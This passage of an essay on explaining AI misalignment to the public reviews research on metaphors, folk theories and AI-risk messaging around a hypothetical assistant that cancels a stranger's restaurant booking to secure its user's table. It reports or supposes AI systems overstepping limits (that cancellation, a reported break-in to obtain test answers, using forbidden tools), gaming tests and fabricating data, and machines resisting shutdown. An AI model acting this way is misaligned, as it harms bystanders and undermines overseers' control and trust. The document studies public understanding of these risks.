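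Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined a selection of British articles about AI causing human extinction to see who promotes the idea and whose views are missing. She notes that commercial pressure can push journalists towards sensational headlines and appeals to fear, and that myths about a technology can raise a company's share price whatever its products can do. A close reading can show how such articles work, but not how often industry figures appear in them.

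Much of the coverage doesn't clearly describe the problem that remedies are meant to solve. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to sort sentences by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or a danger. After ChatGPT's release, warnings took up a much larger share of the sentences about danger. Unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more frequent. Readers who aren't told what might happen, or to whom, can't judge whether a law or a permissions screen would help.

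*Less hype, more drama*, a study by researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen, examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It found more doubt and tension than simple hype, but also a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". Horváthová, drawing on the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, explains that people who believe technology develops by its own logic concentrate on adapting to it and give up trying to steer it.

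## What do people learn from an errand example?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people understand misalignment better after an errand example than after an abstract definition or a story about extinction. The closest studies are *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which compared messages about AI risk by how well they mobilised people, and a small pilot study by Wilson, which measured readers' concern and their support for regulation. These measures don't show whether people understood misalignment, because someone could become much more worried after hearing about Ruth's table and still think that her assistant had a grudge against the stranger.

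A test of understanding wouldn't be hard to run. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) explained to some participants how language models work, then used multiple-choice questions to check whether they had understood. One question was whether a model produces text by predicting the next word, copying, using a search engine or following strict rules. To test understanding of misalignment, researchers could give one group Ruth's story, another the story of the full booking sheet and a third a definition, then describe some new cases and ask each group which ones were misalignment, and why.

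Until someone does this, the nearest evidence comes from research on how people learn from stories about other subjects, and from surveys of what they already believe about AI.

### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour receives a strong dose.

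Some of the students had already read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he sends small groups down different roads and they all reach the fortress at the same time. This is the same solution with soldiers instead of rays.

| What the students had | Share who solved the medical puzzle |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 students; 10% of 10 in a later experiment |
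| The general's story among two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The general's story alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The general's story and a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| The general's story among two others, and a hint | 92% of 12 |

In the experiment with three stories, the hint was only that one of them might help, not which one or how. Students with and without the hint remembered about three quarters of the points in the general's story, but most of those who got no hint didn't connect it with the patient. One student who did think of the story wrote that it "showed a unique way to attack a problem", which is true but too general to help treat a tumour. A listener who concludes from Ruth's story that AI can be unpredictable has learned something similarly general.

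A story can also suggest a wrong answer. In another experiment, 45 students made up their own plans for the general before they saw the medical puzzle. Of the 24 who wanted to send small groups down one road, one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That doesn't work, because the healthy tissue gets the same treatment as the tumour. The students chose their own plans, so the difference could have another cause, but some of them seem to have correctly transferred a principle that was wrong for the puzzle.

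The groups were small, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the effect of the hint seems to be. Bauernschmidt found it again in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and Pedone et al. (2001) summarise Gick and Holyoak's work with similar figures: about 10% without a story, about 30% with one, and roughly another 50 percentage points after a hint.

Suppose someone hears about Ruth's table and a few days later reads that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The two cases share a principle but little else. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people connect two cases unprompted much less often when the cases come from different subjects and don't resemble each other on the surface. That person would probably connect Ruth's table with Andrew's gym class, because both involve bookings. So an errand example may teach people mainly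 about errands, unless the storyteller says what else it applies to.

This extrapolates from a harder task. The students had to invent a solution, whereas a newspaper reader only has to notice a resemblance. Anyone who tells Ruth's story has also usually said that it is about the risks of AI, which is a kind of hint.

Adding a moral at the end of the example may not be enough. Needham and Begg (1991) describe later experiments in which people rarely used the principle unprompted, even when the experimenter had stated it or drawn a diagram of it. Two stories worked better than one, but another team found no benefit from two when a different experimenter handed out the puzzle, printed in a different ink and typeface. Three stories also worked better than one, but only when people made specific comparisons between them.

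A good partner for Ruth's story would therefore look unlike it, and the storyteller would ask what the two had in common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a suitable case, a data-entry job with something missing. A model games this test by making up an answer instead of leaving it out or reporting the problem. The subjects differ, but in both cases the honest reply was "I couldn't do that", and the software found a way to finish anyway.

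### How much can one word do?

People who explain misalignment also argue about whether to call the machine a genie, a golem or a rogue. The best-known experiments on choosing a metaphor are about crime. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report that described rising crime in an invented city, Addison, as either a beast or a virus. According to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, 56% of those who read about a virus wanted more law enforcement and 44% wanted social reform. Support for enforcement was higher among those who read about a beast. When the researchers asked which parts of the report had influenced them, only 3% mentioned the metaphor. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

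The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that it works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If that is right, a headline about a "rogue" assistant shapes how readers interpret the facts below it, and a correction in the last paragraph comes too late to prevent this.

But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, didn't find the effect in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version that called crime simply a "problem", and in two of the experiments they asked for people's views before as well as after reading. People moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, so just reading about crime seemed to be enough to shift their views. Three of the experiments were too small to detect a small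 effect, but the fourth was large enough.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, had changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people scored the schemes 59 in 2011, while a new group scored them 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the schemes as reform, the effect appeared in the other team's fourth experiment and in two new experiments of their own, each with more than 500 people.

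Changing how you count an answer after seeing the data is a bit suspicious, especially as the 2011 score came from only 35 people. The second new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch and offered a simple choice between street patrols and better schools. The effect is probably real but small. The experiments also measured which policy people preferred, and someone can prefer patrols without misunderstanding crime. I take this to mean that replacing "rogue" with "genie" in an errand example won't do much if the rest of the story stays the same.

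The dispute is more useful as a guide to testing an errand example. Researchers who tell people Ruth's story and then ask them about AI need to know what those people thought beforehand, and what they would have thought after hearing any story about AI. A perfectly neutral comparison may not exist. Thibodeau and Boroditsky showed that "problem" differs from "beast" in vividness as well as in metaphor, and a dictionary definition differs from Ruth's story in the same way.

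### What people already think AI does

Listeners already have ideas about AI when they hear Ruth's story. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "folk theories" for the informal, often half-conscious explanations that people, including experts, use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act.

Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses an American survey about what an AI system does when it answers a question. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it followed a script. Older people tended to assume that programmers had written the rules. The database answer is understandable given how people use chatbots. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report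 that 49% of American adults had used one, most commonly to search for information.

*Meta alignment education*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a few laypeople's answers to the question of how an AI decides what is useful. One wrote, "It does what it's programmed to." The post calls this belief one of the biggest obstacles to explaining alignment, because people have learned it from decades of using ordinary computers.

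Other people think of AI as more like a person. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains were the most common, at about 10% each, followed by search engines (9%), then assistants and robots (8% each). Over that period the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, and comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common. The metaphors also came to imply more warmth and slightly less competence.

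About 4% of people chose a genie or something similar, such as a wizard or a fortune-teller. Cheng and colleagues interpreted these answers as mostly about abilities that seem magical, not orders that the genie takes too literally, though one person did say that a genie "can create positive and negative things". A speaker who mentions a genie to explain misalignment can't assume that the audience will think of a wish granted too literally, as in the story of Midas.

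In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) found a more specific mistake, which is that people seem to assume an AI would choose roughly what they would choose themselves. They asked people to make a series of economic choices, for example about risk, and to predict what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user. People were paid according to how well they did. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what humans chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals' predictions also tended to follow their own choices.

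An errand example is well suited to correcting that assumption because nearly everyone would have told Ruth that the restaurant was full. The same assumption can also mislead readers into calling the AI selfish, since that would be a fair description of a person who cancelled a stranger's booking.

Most of this research is about chatbots that answer questions, so it reveals less about how people imagine an agent deciding what to do next. The industry hasn't made that easy to imagine. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) argues that companies market agents to people with no technical background even though it remains unclear what an "AI agent" is and what it can do. Mathur and Liang (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults and found that they credited agents with social intelligence based on what they could see the agents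 do. Knowing that a model predicts words wouldn't help people much with Ruth's story, since it doesn't explain how a booking got cancelled.

People's folk theories of AI would probably shape how they explain the stranger's table. Those who think AI looks things up would say it found the wrong record. Those who think it follows a script would say that somebody wrote a bad script or that Ruth gave a bad order. Those who think it is like a person would say it was being nasty.

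### Four ways to misread Ruth's table

In its shortest form, the story is that Ruth asked an AI to book a table and it cancelled someone else's reservation. That is accurate, but listeners have to supply the reason themselves. A longer version gives them less room to go wrong:

> Ruth asked her phone's assistant to book a table for four at Marino's on Friday. She gave it the access the company requested on its set-up page. Marino's was full, but the assistant found that the website let anyone cancel any booking, so it cancelled a stranger's and took the table. It had read enough of Ruth's email to tell that she would never have agreed to this. It chose the stranger's booking because that was for four people on Friday, and would have left it alone if another table had come free a minute earlier. Ruth got the dinner she had asked for. If she had told the assistant not to cancel anyone's booking,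 it might have moved the stranger's booking to Monday.

Nobody has tested this wording, and most advice on the subject is also untested. *The best argument is not a simple English Yud essay*, a post about explaining AI risk to outsiders, says that its recommendations rest mainly on the writer's instincts.

#### "She should have been clearer"

Stories about wishes encourage this reading because the joke depends on how the wish is worded. If the assistant books the Marino's in another city, the obvious moral is that Ruth should have named the city. Technical readers also blame the instructions. EHO Musings warned that people who specify only the results "should never be surprised by the methods utilized", and a commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay blamed incomplete, overconfident prompts.

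Clear instructions do prevent some failures. Yue's story would have been much less alarming if her agent had retained her rule. But Schneier and Raghavan mention an experiment in which AI systems under pressure used tools the researchers had explicitly told them not to use.

This is why, in the last sentence of the longer version, Ruth adds the missing instruction and the assistant finds a way round it that is just as bad for the stranger. It also helps to say that the assistant could tell she would object. Otherwise listeners will assume that it misunderstood her and that a few more words would have cleared things up.

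#### "It's just a bug"

Most people have used software that did something stupid, and an errand story that ends in a mess sounds like another ordinary software error. People who compare AI to an assistant may already expect such mistakes. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues described a personal assistant who is "not always perfect and can be prone to making mistakes". The comic versions of Yue's story probably gave listeners the impression of an ordinary error, which in her case was mostly right.

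The best way to discourage readers from thinking the software broke down is to let the errand succeed, so that Ruth gets the right restaurant on the right night.

Specification gaming also differs from an ordinary bug in where it comes from and how far it spreads. If an assistant reads the wrong column of a calendar, you would expect the problem to be limited to calendars. Specification gaming may often start in training, when a system learns that cheating earns a good score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a model on many small, low-stakes cheats. The model then cheated in new settings, and in some cases it did harmful things unrelated to the original cheats.

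The problem may still be fixable. The same paper reports that some countermeasures reduced the spread when Anthropic saw something similar in its own training. A storyteller who insists too hard that misalignment is not a bug could leave people thinking that it is inevitable.

#### "It's her own fault"

In an errand story, the user makes the first decision, and the company that built the assistant usually doesn't appear. If the user is also rich, careless or an expert who should have known better, listeners have someone to blame before the AI does anything. Andrew's question about jumping the queue had this effect on some readers.

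Ruth therefore needs to be an ordinary user who asks the product for a table, which is what it is for, and gives it the access the company requested. It also helps to mention the company and to leave out details that make her look foolish, such as a warning she clicked past.

Readers can blame Ruth and still understand the example. They might think she owes the stranger a dinner because she chose to use the assistant, and also be able to explain why the assistant cancelled the booking. They misread the example if they treat Ruth's responsibility as the explanation for the cancellation. "She shouldn't have trusted it" explains why the assistant was able to cancel the booking, but not why it did.

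#### "It did it on purpose, to be nasty"

Because the stranger is a victim, readers may look for a villain, and the choice of verbs can make this worse. Saying that the assistant "stole" the table or "sneaked" into the website makes it sound ill-intentioned, whereas saying that it "was trying to get Ruth a table" points to the right cause. Schneier and Raghavan call their genies indifferent, but they end their essay by proposing to measure how often the genies "betray us", which implies deliberate disloyalty.

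Denying the malice may not help much, because "the AI wasn't being spiteful" makes a listener think of spite. It seems better to explain that the assistant cancelled that booking because it was the right size on the right night. The detail about the other table does the most to rule out spite, since a spiteful assistant would have cancelled the stranger's booking anyway.

### What the catastrophe teaches by mistake

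The story of the full booking sheet avoids some of these problems. Nobody who hears that a machine has taken over the world's computers will conclude only that the restaurant chain should have phrased its request better. But people who hear apocalyptic stories have usually seen films like them, and those films influence how they understand the story.

AISafety.info explains why many researchers dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. Popular culture treats Skynet, the films' computer system, as malicious, but "amoral" would be more accurate. The films also feature humanoid killer robots, which are an unlikely way for an AI to do harm. Among the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, the robot group included some that named the Terminator.

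According to AISafety.info, people who defend the comparison argue that Skynet attacks humans because they threaten its goals, and that it fights back when they try to disable it. A viewer who noticed this would understand a good deal about power-seeking. *KISS AI Safety*, another post about how to explain the subject, argues that advocates shouldn't be embarrassed by the Terminator. In the writer's experience, non-technical people easily grasp how we could make something more powerful than ourselves and lose control of it. I can believe that they grasp the danger, but it isn't clear that they could say why the machine would resist, since that explanation is equally consistent with a machine that hates us.

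Experts disagree about what the public gets wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said the most pressing risk was evil corporations, not "evil AI destroying humanity". Another thought the mistake was to look for a rogue AI instead of slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. A third said the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe as impossible. The first two were objecting to more than how the public imagines an AI's motives, so a better version of the booking sheet story wouldn't satisfy them.

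In some films, the machine awakens and starts wanting things. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that stories about AI tend to mix up autonomy (acting without step-by-step instructions) with sentience (being able to feel). The booking system needs a lot of autonomy but no sentience. Russell's coffee robot likewise protects its off switch without minding what happens to itself.

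A catastrophe story encourages the confusion because it needs a turning point. The system fills in bookings at first and later copies itself onto other companies' computers, so listeners look for what changed in between. The storyteller can explain that the system's aim was a full booking sheet throughout, and that its ability to get one grew.

An errand story hardly has this problem, because nobody imagines that Ruth's phone became conscious to book a restaurant. This affects what people would look out for afterwards. Someone who expects AI to become conscious will watch for a machine that talks about its feelings, and won't worry much about an assistant that quietly keeps an extra way into Ruth's email.

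## Which AI risk messages persuade the public?

Experiments on AI risk messages mostly measure persuasion rather than understanding. Researchers test warnings about extinction, jobs, children or misinformation, and ask people what they believe, what worries them or what would make them act.

### What people pick

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

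The study used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times, usually alongside different messages.

A simple way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as least compelling, and divide by how often it appeared. In this survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2.

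MaxDiff avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people rate nearly everything highly. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero. They rank the themes against each other but don't measure whether any of the 18 messages would persuade people to act, such as by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

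Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to concrete, immediate risks and not to abstract ones. Weapons of mass destruction don't fit this so well, since they came third, ahead of mental health, though hardly anyone encounters them in daily life. The researchers suggest that worries about global security made those messages more persuasive. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, a single-sentence story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was zero. This is a small reason for caution about using very short stories, though one sentence about therapy isn't much like the example of Ruth's table.

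The researchers have a stake in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for building public pressure to regulate AI. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but they chose the themes and the messages, and three short messages can't represent every way of talking about extinction. None of the six themes covered errands. The study also recorded only what people said would move them, not whether they would sign a real petition.

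A MaxDiff ranking can hide how much people worry about the risks they place near the bottom. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking survey from the same month, in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, jobs came fourth and superintelligence came thirteenth, though many of the scores were close together, so thirteenth is only approximate. The average for superintelligence was still above 2, which meant "somewhat concerned".

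### Does worry about jobs lead anywhere?

In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this concern with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested warnings about jobs more directly, on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

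Taken together, the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment, but hardly changed their support for retraining schemes, a universal basic income or other policies. Only the forecast for 2060 raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found it easier to believe than the forecasts for earlier dates.

So a message about jobs can beat 17 other messages and still do little compared with no message at all. The two studies used different wording and took place 19 months apart, so people may have changed their minds about AI and work in between. Still, the public's worry about jobs hadn't caused much political conflict. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue even though it was widely expected to transform work.

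Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to general rules, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, which could also catch catastrophic problems. They admit that this pressure might lead only to age limits on chatbots. That would be a poor result for anyone worried about misalignment, because a system restricted to adults could still cancel a stranger's booking.

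### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Critics of apocalyptic framing often say it distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

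One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

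| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
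| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. This effect was small, at 7% of the scale's range, but people had read only five headlines.

Only one row of the table supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the future impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The drop didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger. The other changes were upwards, although most were too small to distinguish from chance. If extinction headlines do distract individual readers, the effect is probably weak.

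Somewhat strangely, people in the third experiment thought existential risks would have about as much impact as present harms if they happened. Taken literally, this means that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software or misinformation. Some people may have been unable to set aside how unlikely they thought extinction was, or a ten-point scale may be too short for the comparison.

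The critics can also reply that they were mostly talking about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that individuals get distracted. It adds that governments, funders and regulators could still neglect present harms because they are busy with speculative ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with headlines can't settle whether institutions do this.

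Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, but not the reverse. Someone who tells errand stories might worry that listeners who hear about small failures will think less about large ones.

### What happens when people read a whole article?

An article has room for an explanation and a remedy, which a headline usually leaves out. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

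The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing, and the share who rated it as extremely low was a third as large as among those who read nothing. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with no article. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three weren't significant. Those readers also found their article more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work. The study used only one article for each tone, so the result could reflect something about the writing other than tone. Johanna asks readers to interpret it with caution because the study tested too many things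 without firm hypotheses.

A warning about extinction can increase support for regulation even if extinction ranks last among the themes in a MaxDiff survey. Other researchers have assumed that such warnings are powerful. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, uses a set of doomsday articles to check that its experiment can detect any change of opinion.

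### How far does an argument move people?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked people how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, showed them an argument that AI is dangerous, and then asked again. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four of these polls, with about 570 people in all.

In the first, small poll, a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Some of those who lowered their estimates had said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points,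 from an initial average of 24%.

The polls included a dummy argument as a check. AI Impacts presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. This suggests that "compelling" is an ambiguous word to use in a survey. MaxDiff also relies on what people find compelling, though having to choose between messages may make them think harder.

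AI Impacts called the polls "small and scrappy". Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, and answers changed depending on whether people used a slider, buttons or a text box. One person rated an argument four out of five but then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The change was larger at the Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares talked about razor crabs. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

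The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the midpoint of the range that the middle person chose. If the middle answer moves up from the first of these ranges to the second, the median rises by 20 points.

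The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine moved up, none moved down, and their average rose by 12 points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 moved down and none moved up.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at around 50% or more. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About 180 people attended, and another 40 answered the first survey but not the second, so the results could miss some who were bored or unconvinced. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, the speaker, who also helped write up the results. The event probably changed some minds, especially among newcomers, but it gives little idea of how people who hadn't chosen to come would respond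 to him.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Suppose Ruth goes to a talk like this one, and it raises her estimate of the chance that AI will end in disaster from 10% to 30%. She is still more worried about losing her job, so in a MaxDiff survey the next day she picks the message about jobs. Kestin and Soares would count her as someone whose view had shifted, while Trippenbach and colleagues would record another loss for the existential risk message. She doesn't write to her representative about either issue, so her representative doesn't learn of her concerns.

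The researchers also used different comparisons. MaxDiff compares messages with each other. Hoes and Gilardi, Johanna, and Menon and Zhang compared people who had read something with people who hadn't. AI Impacts and the Harvard survey compared people's answers with their own earlier answers.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, used a fourth method, asking people whether the text they had just read had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Of 100 Americans, 79% said it had made them more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, where people had to give a number twice, only 20% gave a higher number the second time. The texts differed, but the question probably explains a good part of the gap, because yes is the polite answer when someone gives you an alarming article and asks whether it affected you.

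Even if a message changes what people believe about AI risk, they may not make it a priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can agree that a problem is important without having to put it above others, as a ranking requires.

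*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses Google searches as evidence that personal tragedies do more to raise AI's priority. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old in California had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. The researchers warn that search volume is volatile and doesn't necessarily lead to lasting political action. The rise also followed a single, terrible, heavily covered event, so it doesn't show that everyday harms in general get people to think about regulation.

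### What this means for errand examples

No experiment seems to compare a story about a concrete AI accident with a warning about extinction. Wilson's pilot study comes closest. It gave each of four texts to 25 people, then scored their answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned) and used a similar scale for federal regulation.

| Text | Concern about catastrophe | Support for regulation |
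|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| An eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a huge company | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| AI takes goals literally and seeks power to achieve them | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The last text uses the same ideas as many errand examples. It mentions the genie and King Midas, a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a future system that seeks more computing power to design a nuclear power station. It scored lowest on concern, which looks discouraging.

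But the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance (the p-values were 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). With 25 people per group, a study can reliably detect only very large differences. The text was also more of a lesson than a story. It defined terms such as "rational agent" and "general intelligence", and it didn't show anyone making an everyday request, such as asking for a cup of tea. The highest-scoring story also includes small accidents, such as an executive's AI mistakenly sending a threatening message to a rival company's lawyer. But it goes on to describe AIs that run whole countries, so there is no way to tell which part people responded to.

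In the Clearer Thinking survey reported by Travis M., half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also saw a longer description with examples, such as scammers who copy a child's voice to get money from a parent. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many participants may have already made up their minds, since about three quarters said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Concrete examples don't always make people more worried, though they might still help people understand.

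#### Is it enough for a harm to be close to home?

The success of messages about jobs and children may not carry over to errand examples. All three concern ordinary life, but losing a dinner reservation is far less serious than losing a job. A story like Ruth's should also work if people respond to messages about jobs because the danger feels close, but it may not if they respond because they also have a lot to lose.

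The Clearer Thinking ranking slightly favours the second explanation. Scams, which are both familiar and costly, came second. Low-quality AI content, which most internet users must have seen, came fourteenth, just below superintelligence. Few people have much to lose from a bad AI-generated picture. The scores for low-quality content and superintelligence were close, so their order doesn't mean much, but familiarity alone clearly didn't put a problem near the top.

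Making a risk feel closer doesn't always change people's views on policy. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people write stories with an AI about how their own lives would go under different policies on science funding and satellite cyber security. Compared with reading an ordinary short story about the same risk, this made the risk feel closer by similar amounts for both subjects, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). But attitudes to policy changed by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on attitudes to science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

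Storytellers could raise the stakes while still using an errand. For example, Ruth's assistant might cancel a stranger's hospital appointment to get Ruth an earlier one. This would be the same kind of misalignment as cancelling the stranger's table, but the harm would be more than a nuisance. This version might persuade more people. That is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

Message research has begun to include real incidents with higher stakes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a longer message that worked well in focus groups and had the Hugging Face break-in as its middle part. The message started with jobs and harm to children, so its success doesn't show how well the incident would work alone.

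#### A fairer test

An experiment testing how well people understand Ruth's table and the full booking sheet could also measure persuasion. It would need two more groups, one reading about the hospital appointment and one reading an article unrelated to AI. The researchers could ask participants for their views again a few weeks later and offer them a real petition, because people who say they would sign one may not do it.

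For about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations, like the one for science funding, each group would need about 625 people, or 2,500 altogether. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that divides 16 by the square of the difference in standard deviations (16 / 0.16² = 625). The total is 25 times as many people as Wilson had, but only about half as many as took part in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

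## Do small incidents make large risks believable?

Someone who hears that an AI agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class might take it as a sign of worse to come, or might conclude that AI mishaps are minor and that people get over them. There is some evidence for each reaction, but none of it comes from tests of errand examples.

### What changed between two rounds of focus groups

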